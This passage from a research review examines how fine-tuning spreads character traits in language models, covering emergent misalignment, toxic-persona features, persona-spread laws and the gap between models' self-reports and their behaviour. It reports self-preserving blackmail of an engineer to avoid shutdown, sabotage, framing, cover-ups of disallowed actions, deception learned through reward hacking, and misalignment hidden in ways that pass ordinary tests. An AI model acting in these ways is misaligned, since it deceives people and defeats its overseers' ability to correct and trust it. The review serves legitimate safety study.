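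In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and no set of correct answers did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

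Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four smaller open models. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and trained a control version on sound advice about the same subject. Each version answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence. The ranges below cover the three subjects.

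| Model | Misaligned after harmful advice | Misaligned after sound advice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | 0–0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–27% | 0–0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 0–0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | 0% |

The models differed clearly from the controls. But even the worst model gave misaligned answers only about a third of the time, so the new character hadn't completely replaced the old one.

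Wang and colleagues also found limits to the effect. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Models fine-tuned on text written by people became broadly misaligned only if the training made them slightly incoherent or they were already slightly misaligned.

### How examples could select a character

Marks and colleagues' persona account, on which fine-tuning examples serve as evidence about who is writing, explains much of this.

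Suppose a helpful programmer leaves a serious flaw in 1 percent of programs and a saboteur leaves one in 50 percent. Each flawed program multiplies the odds in favor of the saboteur by 50, so four multiply them by 6.25 million. Even if the odds started at a million to one against the saboteur, they would end at about 6 to 1 in favor. A saboteur would probably give bad advice about money too. But if the user asks for a flawed program to show a class, both characters would write one, so the odds don't change.

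Most of the answers in Vetter's experiments weren't misaligned, although this arithmetic, taken literally, implies that a model trained on thousands of flawed programs or harmful answers should be certain it is playing a villain. One possible reason is that other characters also fit the examples, such as a programmer who is careless about security but otherwise decent. Fine-tuning also changes a network gradually and doesn't have to follow the rules of probability.

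Betley and colleagues' follow-up on "weird generalization" comes closer to imitating an individual. They fine-tuned a model on narrow biographical facts that were each harmless but together matched Adolf Hitler, and the model adopted his whole persona. The facts couldn't have supplied all of it, so the model presumably filled in the rest from what people have written about him. This wouldn't work for the clerk, whom nobody has written about. A model trained on a list of the clerk's habits would probably adopt the most similar character it had already learned.

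### Directions inside the model

If fine-tuning selects a character, there should be signs of this inside the network. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. To find a direction that corresponds to a trait, researchers can record the activations for responses that show the trait and for responses to the same prompts that don't, then subtract one average from the other:

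$$v = \mu_{\text{trait}} - \mu_{\text{no trait}}$$

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) call such directions persona vectors. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) cite this work as evidence that a shift in activations toward a persona vector can predict a change in behavior. Researchers can also steer a model by adding the vector to its activations while it writes, to see whether the trait becomes stronger.

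Wang and colleagues searched for directions without choosing the trait in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Of the 2.1 million features it found in GPT-4o, they examined the 1,000 whose activation had increased most after training on wrong answers, then identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One of these, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. They had trained the autoencoder on pretraining text, so the feature probably existed before fine-tuning.

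Wang and colleagues also found broad misalignment in models trained by reinforcement learning, which were rewarded for wrong answers but shown no examples of them. This happened even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer. They think the models already had a representation of a misaligned character that training could draw on. Such a character appeared in some of these models' written reasoning, for instance as a "bad boy" persona.

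Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with 35 percent after fine-tuning. Strengthening features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had increased almost never had this effect. Different features brought out different characters, however. Of the three strongest features in Gemma 2, one led to fantasies of ruling the world, another to strict pronouncements about how men and women should behave, and the third to speeches calling for mass action.

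Steering shows that a feature can cause misaligned behavior, but not that fine-tuning caused the misalignment through that feature. In Vetter's experiments, the features that fine-tuning had increased most weren't the ones that caused the most misalignment when strengthened. Weakening the most harmful features in Qwen and Gemma 2 also did not consistently correct the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

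Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training the models on these human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The clerk's archive shares something with each dataset, since a person wrote it but much of it consists of requests and replies. The clerk's character might spread easily if the question-and-answer form caused the difference. But if the phrasing of model-written text caused it, results from such text may exaggerate how far the clerk's character would spread.

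### Other explanations for the spread

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. On this view, the model mainly loses its old restraints rather than taking on a new character. Vetter's results partly support this. Fine-tuning on harmful advice weakened features linked to refusals, empathy and the assistant's identity, and strengthening those features made the models less misaligned.

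In Wang's results, a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version after training on wrong answers. Erosion can't easily explain this, because the model had no safety training to lose. Fine-tuning may have eroded its earlier training to be helpful, but a loss of helpfulness alone wouldn't easily explain why it suggested robbing a bank. Losing restraints and taking on a new character could also happen together.

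Minegishi and colleagues (2026), whose work Vetter and colleagues describe, offer a geometric explanation. A model has far more features than dimensions to store them in, so their directions overlap, and strengthening one feature can strengthen others close to it. If the features of bad medical advice happen to lie near toxic ones, training on the first could make a model toxic without the model inferring anything about who is speaking. This doesn't rule out the persona account, since features might lie close together because the same kinds of character display them. If they lie close together for some unrelated reason, only the geometric account predicts that the behavior will spread.

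### The probit-linear law

Mukherjee and colleagues measured how closely a model's behavior outside the training domain follows its behavior inside it. They fine-tuned five open models of different sizes and designs on two personas. The unsafe persona gives dangerous advice, such as telling a novice skateboarder to start with large flights of stairs and skip the protective gear. The sycophantic persona agrees with whatever the user believes. For example, it tells a user with high blood sugar that it is fine to cut their insulin dose without seeing a doctor.

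Mukherjee and colleagues trained the unsafe persona on either medical advice or extreme sports, and tested it on both of these as well as cooking, cybersecurity, home repair and social life. They trained the sycophantic persona on either legal or medical advice, and tested it on both and on finance, security and sports. This gave 10 pairs of different training and test domains for the unsafe persona and 8 for the sycophantic one. Another language model judged whether each answer showed the persona. They also varied the learning rate and other training settings, so some models barely learned the persona while others showed it in nearly every answer.

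For each pair of domains, the results lie close to a straight line once both rates are converted to probits:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the share of answers that show the persona in the training domain, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the share in the other domain. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 98 percent becomes 2. On this scale, going from 98 to 99.9 percent is about as big a step as going from 50 to 84. The slope $\beta$ measures how much behavior outside the training domain changes when behavior inside it changes, and $\alpha$ is the intercept.

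Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 80 percent of medical questions, which is .84 on the probit scale. With a slope of .63 and an intercept of 0, the value for home repair is .53, or 70 percent unsafe answers. With a slope of .37, it is .31, or 62 percent. Both slopes come from the study's experiments with medical advice and home repair, but the intercept of 0 is only for illustration.

| Rate in the training domain | Other domain, slope .63 | Other domain, slope .37 |
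|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 70% | 62% |
| 95% | 85% | 73% |

A shallower slope doesn't always mean less spread, as the first row shows, because the intercept also matters. If the intercept were −1, a rate of 80 percent in the training domain would give 32 percent with the steeper slope and 25 percent with the shallower one.

The five models mostly followed the same line for a given pair of domains. In each of the 14 pairs in the main analysis, a single line accounted for about 90 percent or more of the variation in the transformed rates. This is surprising, since the models came from four families and one, Falcon Mamba, isn't a transformer. One exception was OLMo, which had a slope of .16 when trained on extreme sports and tested on medical questions, while the other models had slopes from .39 to .66.

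"Unsafe" has a broad meaning in this study. For example, an answer about home repair counts as unsafe if it encourages someone to work on wiring without turning off the power. When Mukherjee and colleagues applied Betley's stricter standard to 547,156 of the answers, the share of bad answers fell from 25.4 percent to 4.3 percent, though the rates still followed a similar pattern. So most of what spread was careless advice, with much less of the open malice that emergent misalignment is known for.

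### What changes the slope

The usual ways of restraining fine-tuning hardly changed the slope. Weight decay, which discourages large parameter values, and low-rank adaptation, which limits the form of changes to the model, each changed the slope by at most .13 in the largest Qwen model. These methods, along with shorter training and a lower learning rate, reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the persona.

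Training only some of the layers had a bigger effect. For medical advice and home repair, training only the first three layers gave a slope of .63, and training only the last three gave .37. Across the five models and ten pairs of domains for the unsafe persona, training the last layers gave a lower slope than training the first layers in 48 of 50 cases.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether training the last layers reduced spread as well as the slope by comparing runs that had learned the persona about equally well. Training the last layers gave fewer unsafe answers outside the training domain in 63 percent of comparisons, but the median difference was only 2 percentage points. When both runs gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the training domain, training the last layers reduced the spread in 94 percent of comparisons, by a median of 28 percentage points.

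Nobody knows why depth matters. Steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. If the early layers held the representation of an unsafe character, steering them should also have produced the widest spread. The effect of depth may have little to do with character, because the slope also fell with depth when Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model on an ordinary reading-comprehension task.

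### Why sycophancy spreads more evenly

For the sycophantic persona, by contrast, the slope was near 1 and the intercept near 0 whether the first or last layers changed, so a model that was sycophantic about law was roughly as sycophantic about finance. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy spreads more easily than unsafe advice, and that the new domains behave like part of the training domain.

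The prompts may explain some of this. In both printed examples of sycophancy, the user gives their name and then states a mistaken belief, about a legal letter in one and blood sugar in the other. If the test prompts have the same form, they all contain the trigger for sycophancy, whatever their subject. Law and finance would then differ only as settings, like a dining hall and a school bus where older boys tease a child. Unsafe advice has no such shared trigger, because what makes an answer dangerous depends on the subject, such as mushrooms or electrical wiring.

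Sycophancy also looks easier to predict when the researchers fit each line to four models and use it to predict the fifth. The usual score, $R^2$, is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the fifth model's average.

| | Unsafe persona | Sycophantic persona |
|---|---|---|
| Median $R^2$ | .67 | .94 |
| Tests with a score below 0 | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |
| Median typical error | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |

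The difference looks less important in the last row, where the predictions for the two personas were off by about the same number of percentage points. $R^2$ measures errors relative to how much the rates vary, so the same error gives a lower $R^2$ when a model's rates stay much the same across its training runs. The lowest $R^2$ was −6.81, for OLMo trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking, where the typical error was 14.3 points.

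An error of 10 points would be large for an employer. The line also has to come from models whose behavior in both domains is already known. The clerk's archive couldn't provide that information, but tests in a simulated unaudited office could provide some of it.

### Training on reasons

Anthropic has tried to make good behavior spread from one domain to others. In tests with fictional scenarios, its Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of training used to try to prevent this, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.

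The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something wrong but didn't. Misconduct on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new answers with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The AI behaved well in both sets, but in the second it more often discussed its values instead of just ignoring the chance to do wrong. Training on the best version of the second set reduced misconduct to 3 percent.

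A third set bore little resemblance to the tests. In it, a user faced an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule for a good purpose, and the AI gave advice but never faced a temptation itself. Yet 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of the best near-copies, which had brought misconduct down to about 1 percent.

The model trained on advice also did better overall than models trained on the near-copies in a separate audit covering a wider range of misconduct. Training on the near-copies had reduced misconduct on the tests but not on the audit. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had a newer kind of training.

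When an AI doesn't commit blackmail, it might have principles or it might not have noticed the chance, and we may learn little about the reason from its behavior alone. The AI's explanation of why blackmail is wrong helps to distinguish the two cases.

But the advice set also had the advantage that a Claude model had rewritten every answer to match the company's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, so ethical advice alone did little. The rewriting may have worked by adding better reasons or by improving the answers in some other way, and the experiment doesn't show which.

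Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect from an AI in such a story. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name, so its better character was partly tied to the name.

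If the archive doesn't show what the clerk would do with sole control of an unaudited budget, the imitator might fall back on stories in the same way. People rarely write about a clerk in that position unless some of the money goes missing.

An employer could ask the clerk to explain past decisions and advise colleagues about difficult ones, then add the answers to the training data. This would probably make the imitator more honest in the new job, but, as with DAgger, it might become more honest than the clerk. Kutasov and colleagues didn't have this problem because they were trying to make Claude good, not copy anyone.

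### How well character training holds up

Character training aims to change a model's general way of behaving instead of its answers to one kind of question. Models still misbehave after developers try to train them to be good. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents alone don't show whether good character failed to carry over to a new situation or the training went wrong in some other way. Lindsey says his team at Anthropic studies models' inner workings partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

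Results from reinforcement learning are more encouraging but uneven. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic scenarios, and its behavior improved on several broader tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with their own data on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The traits carried over to domains they had left out of training. The model was also better at keeping those traits when prompts told it to adopt a harmful persona, which is a harder test than a new subject. Results on other models were much weaker, and they suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

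Bad character may seem to spread more easily than good character partly because researchers judge the two by different standards. Vetter's worst model was misaligned in 35 percent of its answers, which counts as broad misalignment because the control models were almost never misaligned. If training a model to be honest made it honest in only 35 percent of new situations, people would call the effect narrow.

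Bad character can also be easier to remove, or at least to hide, than these results suggest. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples stopped a model trained on insecure code from misbehaving in their tests. But Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report that common remedies can leave emergent misalignment in place and make it appear only in certain contexts. A model could then pass every ordinary test and still misbehave when something in a prompt resembles its original training. This would be a kind of if-then pattern that the training data produced by accident.

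### Types of character and particular people

Writers have described villains, careless advisers and flatterers in many situations, so a model that has learned to recognize a flatterer talking about law can draw on those descriptions to predict how one would talk about money. None of these experiments shows that a model can make such predictions across subjects for someone whose combination of habits it has never read about. A character may spread to other domains because the model relies on familiar types, much as the digital twins filled in missing details with stereotypes.

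The training sets also leave out most of what makes a person's behavior individual, because nearly every example shows the trait. A real person is sycophantic toward some people and blunt with others, and an archive records both. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers and found that broad misalignment depended on the proportion of incorrect answers, but they did not test whether a model could learn when a particular person behaves badly.

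Suppose the clerk has approved six inflated invoices from a cousin's firm and been scrupulous about everything else. A model imitating the clerk might treat the six as exceptions and act like an ordinary honest clerk, rejecting the cousin's next invoice. Or it might treat them as evidence that the clerk is corrupt and start taking bribes from strangers, which the clerk would never do. In both cases a character would spread to new situations, but it would differ from the clerk's. The first error seems more likely, because only six of the clerk's thousands of decisions involved inflated invoices.

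To test whether an imitator can carry over more than a general type of character, researchers could compare two clerks who are equally strict about office supplies, but one is lenient with senior managers' travel claims and the other with new employees'. They would fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each clerk's supply orders and emails, leaving out everything about travel, and then give both copies the same travel claims. If only the type spreads, the two copies should be about equally strict with everyone. If something more individual spreads, each copy should match its own clerk better than the other one. The test would need many pairs of clerks, since the copies from a single pair could match their clerks by luck, and it would work only if the emails contained some hint of how each clerk sees managers and new employees.

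## Whether a model's traits hold from questionnaire to action

The quickest way to check the clerk's imitator would be to ask it how it would handle the unaudited budget. It would probably describe itself as careful with other people's money. That answer is useful only if it comes from a disposition that also affects how the imitator handles invoices. A model could have learned to call itself careful when asked and still approve every invoice it receives.

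### Self-descriptions and behavior

Language models give fairly steady answers to personality questionnaires. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether those answers predict how the models behave. They gave 12 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, questionnaires on self-control and the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models then did tasks adapted from psychology. In one, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, having been told that some would lose points. To measure sycophancy, another task had them answer a moral dilemma, read a user's opposing opinion and answer again. Other tasks measured social bias and whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

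Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent matched the direction psychologists find in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

Persona prompts changed the models' self-ratings much more than their behavior. Han and colleagues calculated how well a model's scores predicted whether it had been prompted to be agreeable. Each additional standard deviation of self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds of such a prompt by 37 to 81, depending on prompt style, while each additional standard deviation of sycophantic behavior multiplied them by 0.95 to 1.38, where 1 means no information.

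This was a harsh test, partly because broad traits predict specific behaviors poorly in people too. The researchers also analyzed each model separately, and a model's 27 runs differed only in random seed, temperature and a general-purpose prompt. A model with a perfectly steady character would hardly vary between these runs, so there would be little to correlate.

Several of the same researchers dealt with the first problem in a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked 11 models about the specific behavior each task would test, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in the game it was about to play. The questionnaire and the task were either in the same conversation or in separate ones. The first two columns of figures give the correlation between self-report and behavior. The last shows how closely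 a model's behavior matched across the two arrangements.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Match in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Within one conversation, self-reports correlated with behavior at an average of .40 on the first three tasks, about as strongly as people's intentions correlate with their behavior. Big Five scores never correlated above .07 with behavior on those tasks. But the link for sycophancy vanished when the questionnaire was in a separate conversation, because the models' behavior changed. Answering the questions had influenced what the models did next, so the self-report wasn't measuring something that existed beforehand.

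On implicit bias, the more strongly a model's answers expressed an intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its choices were, in both arrangements. An employer who knew that the relationship was reversed could still use the answers to predict the model's choices.

Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clear positive link between self-reports and behavior across separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues also tried prompting the models with 30 character descriptions, which usually made self-reports steadier from one conversation to the next but didn't make behavior match self-reports in any of the other nine models.

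Comparing different models avoids the problem of looking for differences between runs of the same one. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested models with 300 new questions about habits that vary between chatbots, such as adding disclaimers or refusing borderline requests. The 25 models also answered ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the answers. The correlation between the models' self-ratings and people's ratings averaged .09 over five traits. People's ratings correlated at .51 with ratings by other language models, so the models did differ in ways that observers could see.

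Another of Contreras's results suggests that these traits partly reflect how a model answers a particular type of question. Some items asked a model to rate a tendency directly, and others described a short scenario with four options. Both formats were supposed to measure the same tendencies, but their rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice. All 25 models they tested rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness. Yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time when people disagreed about what to do. Models sometimes gave impulsive advice even when people agreed on the cautious option. In one situation, a user had five minutes to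 book a discounted trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 told the user to book it, though all ten people consulted said to wait.

Even where people split evenly, however, a model that received the same situation 20 times made the same recommendation more than 91 percent of the time on average. So the models had definite tendencies in these situations, although repeating an identical prompt is an easy test of stability to pass. Their self-descriptions were a poor guide to those tendencies. A gap between questionnaire and action is a reason to doubt the questionnaire, but it doesn't show that the model has no dispositions.

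Larger and newer models do only somewhat better. In *The Personality Illusion*, the links between questionnaire answers and behavior ran in the same direction as in humans 68 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen's result was clearly above chance. In the follow-up, Qwen's correlation fell from .72 to −.14 when the task moved to a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest models Contreras tested, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. These studies all date from June 2026 or earlier and don't cover later models.

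*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) recommends measuring a model's choices across many concrete situations instead of using questionnaires, partly because frontier models can recognize a test and adjust their answers.

### Simulated people and their own profiles

A persona might still be coherent if the simulated person acts in line with their own stated views. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine open models of up to 12 billion parameters. They gave each agent a background, then asked it alone for its view on a topic, such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, and how open it was to persuasion. Pairs of agents then discussed the topic, and another model scored their agreement from 1 to 5.

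The averages looked sensible. With Gemma 3 12B, agreement fell from 3.76 for agents with the same view to 1.90 for those furthest apart. But the details made less sense. Agreement was 4.8 when both agents liked something and only 2.6 when both disliked it. Among the pairs furthest apart, the agents least open to persuasion agreed the most. Telling both agents to take a firm stance made opposed pairs agree slightly more. At most one of the nine models passed any given detailed test.

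These errors are systematic, so they may come from habits of the underlying model that persist despite the assigned profiles. In a model that imitates a person, such habits could look like a stable character even if they were unrelated to that person.

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) reports similar mismatches in the Trust Game, where one player decides how much money to hand to another, who may return some of it. Agents built on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 stated beliefs about the game that didn't match how they played. Describing the task before asking for those beliefs didn't reduce the mismatch.

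### Changing the situation or only the words

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave four models and two agent systems a Big Five questionnaire before and after a prompt placed them in one of 12 contexts. Six were places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six were life events, such as divorce or losing a job. The study collected 39,240 trait scores, each out of a maximum of 60. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores rose by up to 10 points in some places. Conscientiousness scores for agents built with the AutoGen framework fell by nearly 20 points in several places. Among the life events, divorce and unemployment had the largest effects.

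People also change after losing a job, so a shift isn't a fault in itself. An employer would need to know whether the model shifts the same way next time and whether its actions shift as well. Yu and colleagues measured only questionnaire answers, and their prompts told the models to take the context into account. The shifts may therefore mostly show how models follow instructions.

Rewording the questions is a cleaner test, because the situation stays the same. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave people and models the same personality scales repeatedly and in reworded versions. The models varied more in their scores than people did between repetitions, and answered inconsistently across versions. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's personality depends on its input and isn't a fixed property like a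 person's.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, examined this more precisely by changing one detail of a persona at a time. Each question had two possible answers, A and B. For a persona prompt $P$, they calculated the log odds that the model would choose A:

$$z(P) = \ln \frac{p(A \mid P)}{p(B \mid P)}$$

The effect of an attribute is the change in $z$ when only that attribute changes. Suppose A is a risky investment, and the model chooses it 60 percent of the time when playing someone comfortable with risk and 40 percent of the time when playing someone cautious. The log odds are .405 and −.405, so the effect of risk tolerance is .81.

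They measured 57 attributes in seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a pretrained model and a version with further training. They looked for a rule connecting an attribute's effect before that training, $x$, to its effect afterward, $y$:

$$\hat{y} = g\,x$$

The multiplier $g$ is called a gain. The simplest rule uses the same gain for all attributes, as if training scaled every persona effect by the same factor. A more detailed rule uses a separate gain for each combination of attribute and question type. The researchers fitted both rules on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones.

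The detailed rule predicted the new questions better in six of the seven pairs, and the evidence was strongest for OLMo-3. There, the extra detail reduced the error by an amount equal to 3.1 percent of the total squared size of the effects. The improvement is small, but it means that how training changed each attribute's effect was partly predictable.

The learned pattern often failed when the prompt wording changed. Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts, kept the old gains and adjusted only their overall strength. Gains fitted to the new wording predicted better in all six pairs tested. In three of those pairs, the old gains did significantly worse than a single gain for everything, so the information about which attributes training had affected most was now misleading. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe persona effects as "predictable without being portable." The old pattern often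 remained useful, though, when only the prompt's worked examples or the persona's country changed.

The old and new gains looked nearly identical, with a similarity of .97 to .99, but the similarity fell to between .15 and .63 after the researchers subtracted the average gain. Observers could have misread the campers' behavior in the same way if nobody had subtracted the camp's average.

A single gain already accounted for most of the squared size of the effects within one wording, so the failure concerns the finer pattern. But an individual's character lies largely in that finer pattern. A clerk who distrusts rushed requests should distrust them whether the email says "urgent" or "needed by noon." If an imitator's response depends on the phrase, it has learned something narrower than the clerk's disposition.

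### Looking for if-then patterns inside models

Two studies from 2026 looked inside models for something like the if-then profiles people show. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues prompted two 8-billion-parameter models to show the high or low end of a trait while answering questions on 30 topics. They identified "persona neurons", units in the network that were active at least 10 percentage points more often at one end than the other. These neurons differed by topic. On the researchers' map of the activity, two topics within one trait could be as far apart as two different traits.

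Questions on the same topic also produced similar activity, which Wei and colleagues take as a sign of stable situation-behavior patterns. This is weak evidence because questions about one topic share vocabulary, so some of the similarity would appear even in a model with no personality. The method that produced the clearest clusters is also given the groups in advance and designed to separate them.

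Their method steers the models on a new question by finding the most similar topics and strengthening the neurons linked to the desired trait in those topics. Another model rated, out of 10, how strongly the answers showed each trait. On a new set of questions, the method averaged 9.26, compared with 9.09 for an earlier neuron-steering method and 9.27 for fine-tuning, so taking the topic into account helped only slightly. Stronger expression of a trait also scored higher, even though a real person hardly shows the trait in some situations.

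Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, studied another 8-billion-parameter model. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions, one showing a high level of the trait and one a low level in the same situation. They looked for internal features that were active for one kind of reaction and mostly inactive for the other. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the high reactions and 31 of the low ones. After they reworded the reactions, it was active in 349 of the high ones and 20 of the low ones.

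This result can be consistent with the losses under rewording that Zhou and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. A network can detect conscientiousness in text across many phrasings and still give a different answer when someone rewords a question.

Steering those features moved the model's choices toward either end of each trait across a separate set of situations. This is good evidence that the features can cause behavior associated with the trait, but it doesn't show that the model has a stable tendency without steering.

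The main score also averaged over all the situations, giving the share of choices that showed a high level of the trait, so it can't reveal an if-then profile.

### Matching the mix and matching the situation

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) give clear evidence that a model can copy the variety in people's behavior without learning when each behavior fits. They sorted replies to people seeking advice on Reddit into five stances. One supports the person and another challenges them, both while respecting their ability to decide. Two more are failed versions of these, enabling and cynical, and the fifth gives neutral, practical help.

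Across 1,280 situations, 46.2 percent of the human replies took the supportive stance. For GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the figures ranged from 91.3 to 99.8 percent. Kumar and colleagues call this narrowing "persona collapse." They measure variety as an effective number of stances:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of replies that take stance $i$. The result is 1 if every reply takes the same stance and 5 if the replies are split equally among all five. It was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the three models.

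They then trained three versions of OLMo-3 7B to imitate human replies. On a larger set of situations, training raised the model's effective number of stances from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, compared with 4.08 for people. But agreement with the stance a person had taken in each situation stayed low. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from .077 to between .206 and .215. If chance alone would produce a match 30 percent of the time, a kappa of .21 means a match about 45 percent of the time.

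The first success is also less complete than it looks, because the effective number measures how evenly a model uses the stances, not which ones it uses. In 199 situations where the human reply challenged the person constructively, 57 to 68 percent of the imitators' replies were cynical. Some mismatch is unavoidable, since the human replies came from many people and another adviser might have taken a different stance. A model imitating one consistent person would have a more consistent target.

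Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity identified a suitable stance more accurately than its replies expressed it, so the model had relevant information that was missing from its replies. Representing which stance fits is an ability, but a disposition also requires taking that stance when the situation arises.

### Variation that repeats

A simulated person can also vary too little across situations. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) compared simulated people with 1,667 Reddit users who had each written three posts in different forums. When the model received a fixed persona, 91 percent of the variation in its Big Five scores came from differences between people, compared with about 1 percent in the real posts. Naming the forum in the prompt lowered the simulated figure only to 80 percent.

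The real figure is probably too low. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) reports that two methods of scoring the same trait in these posts correlated at only .06 on average, so much of the apparent variation within people may be measurement error. But 91 percent would be too high even compared with studies in which people rate their own behavior during the day.

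Harry and Feng also checked whether each simulated person departed from the usual response to a forum in the same way as the real person. The correlations were close to zero, from .004 to .026. However, the data set has only one post per person in each forum, so nobody can tell whether the real departures would recur. If they were due to chance, no imitator could have matched them.

They prove that a fixed persona can't match such departures if its writer had no information about them. The proof doesn't cover a persona built from a person's own behavior in many contexts, which the clerk's archive records.

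An employer could check directly whether an imitator's behavior repeats. Suppose two imitators handle three kinds of request, then a month later handle new, differently worded requests of the same kinds. The invented figures show the share of requests that each imitator questions.

| | Senior managers | Colleagues | New suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First imitator, first test | 80% | 10% | 45% |
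| First imitator, second test | 78% | 13% | 44% |
| Second imitator, first test | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Second imitator, second test | 25% | 70% | 40% |

In the first test, the two imitators vary equally from one kind of request to another, and each queries 45 percent of requests overall in both tests. Only the first imitator's variation repeats in the second test, which is evidence for a stable disposition, even if that imitator describes itself as treating everyone alike. The second imitator's strictness with managers disappears when the wording changes, which is evidence against a stable disposition, at least for these kinds of request.

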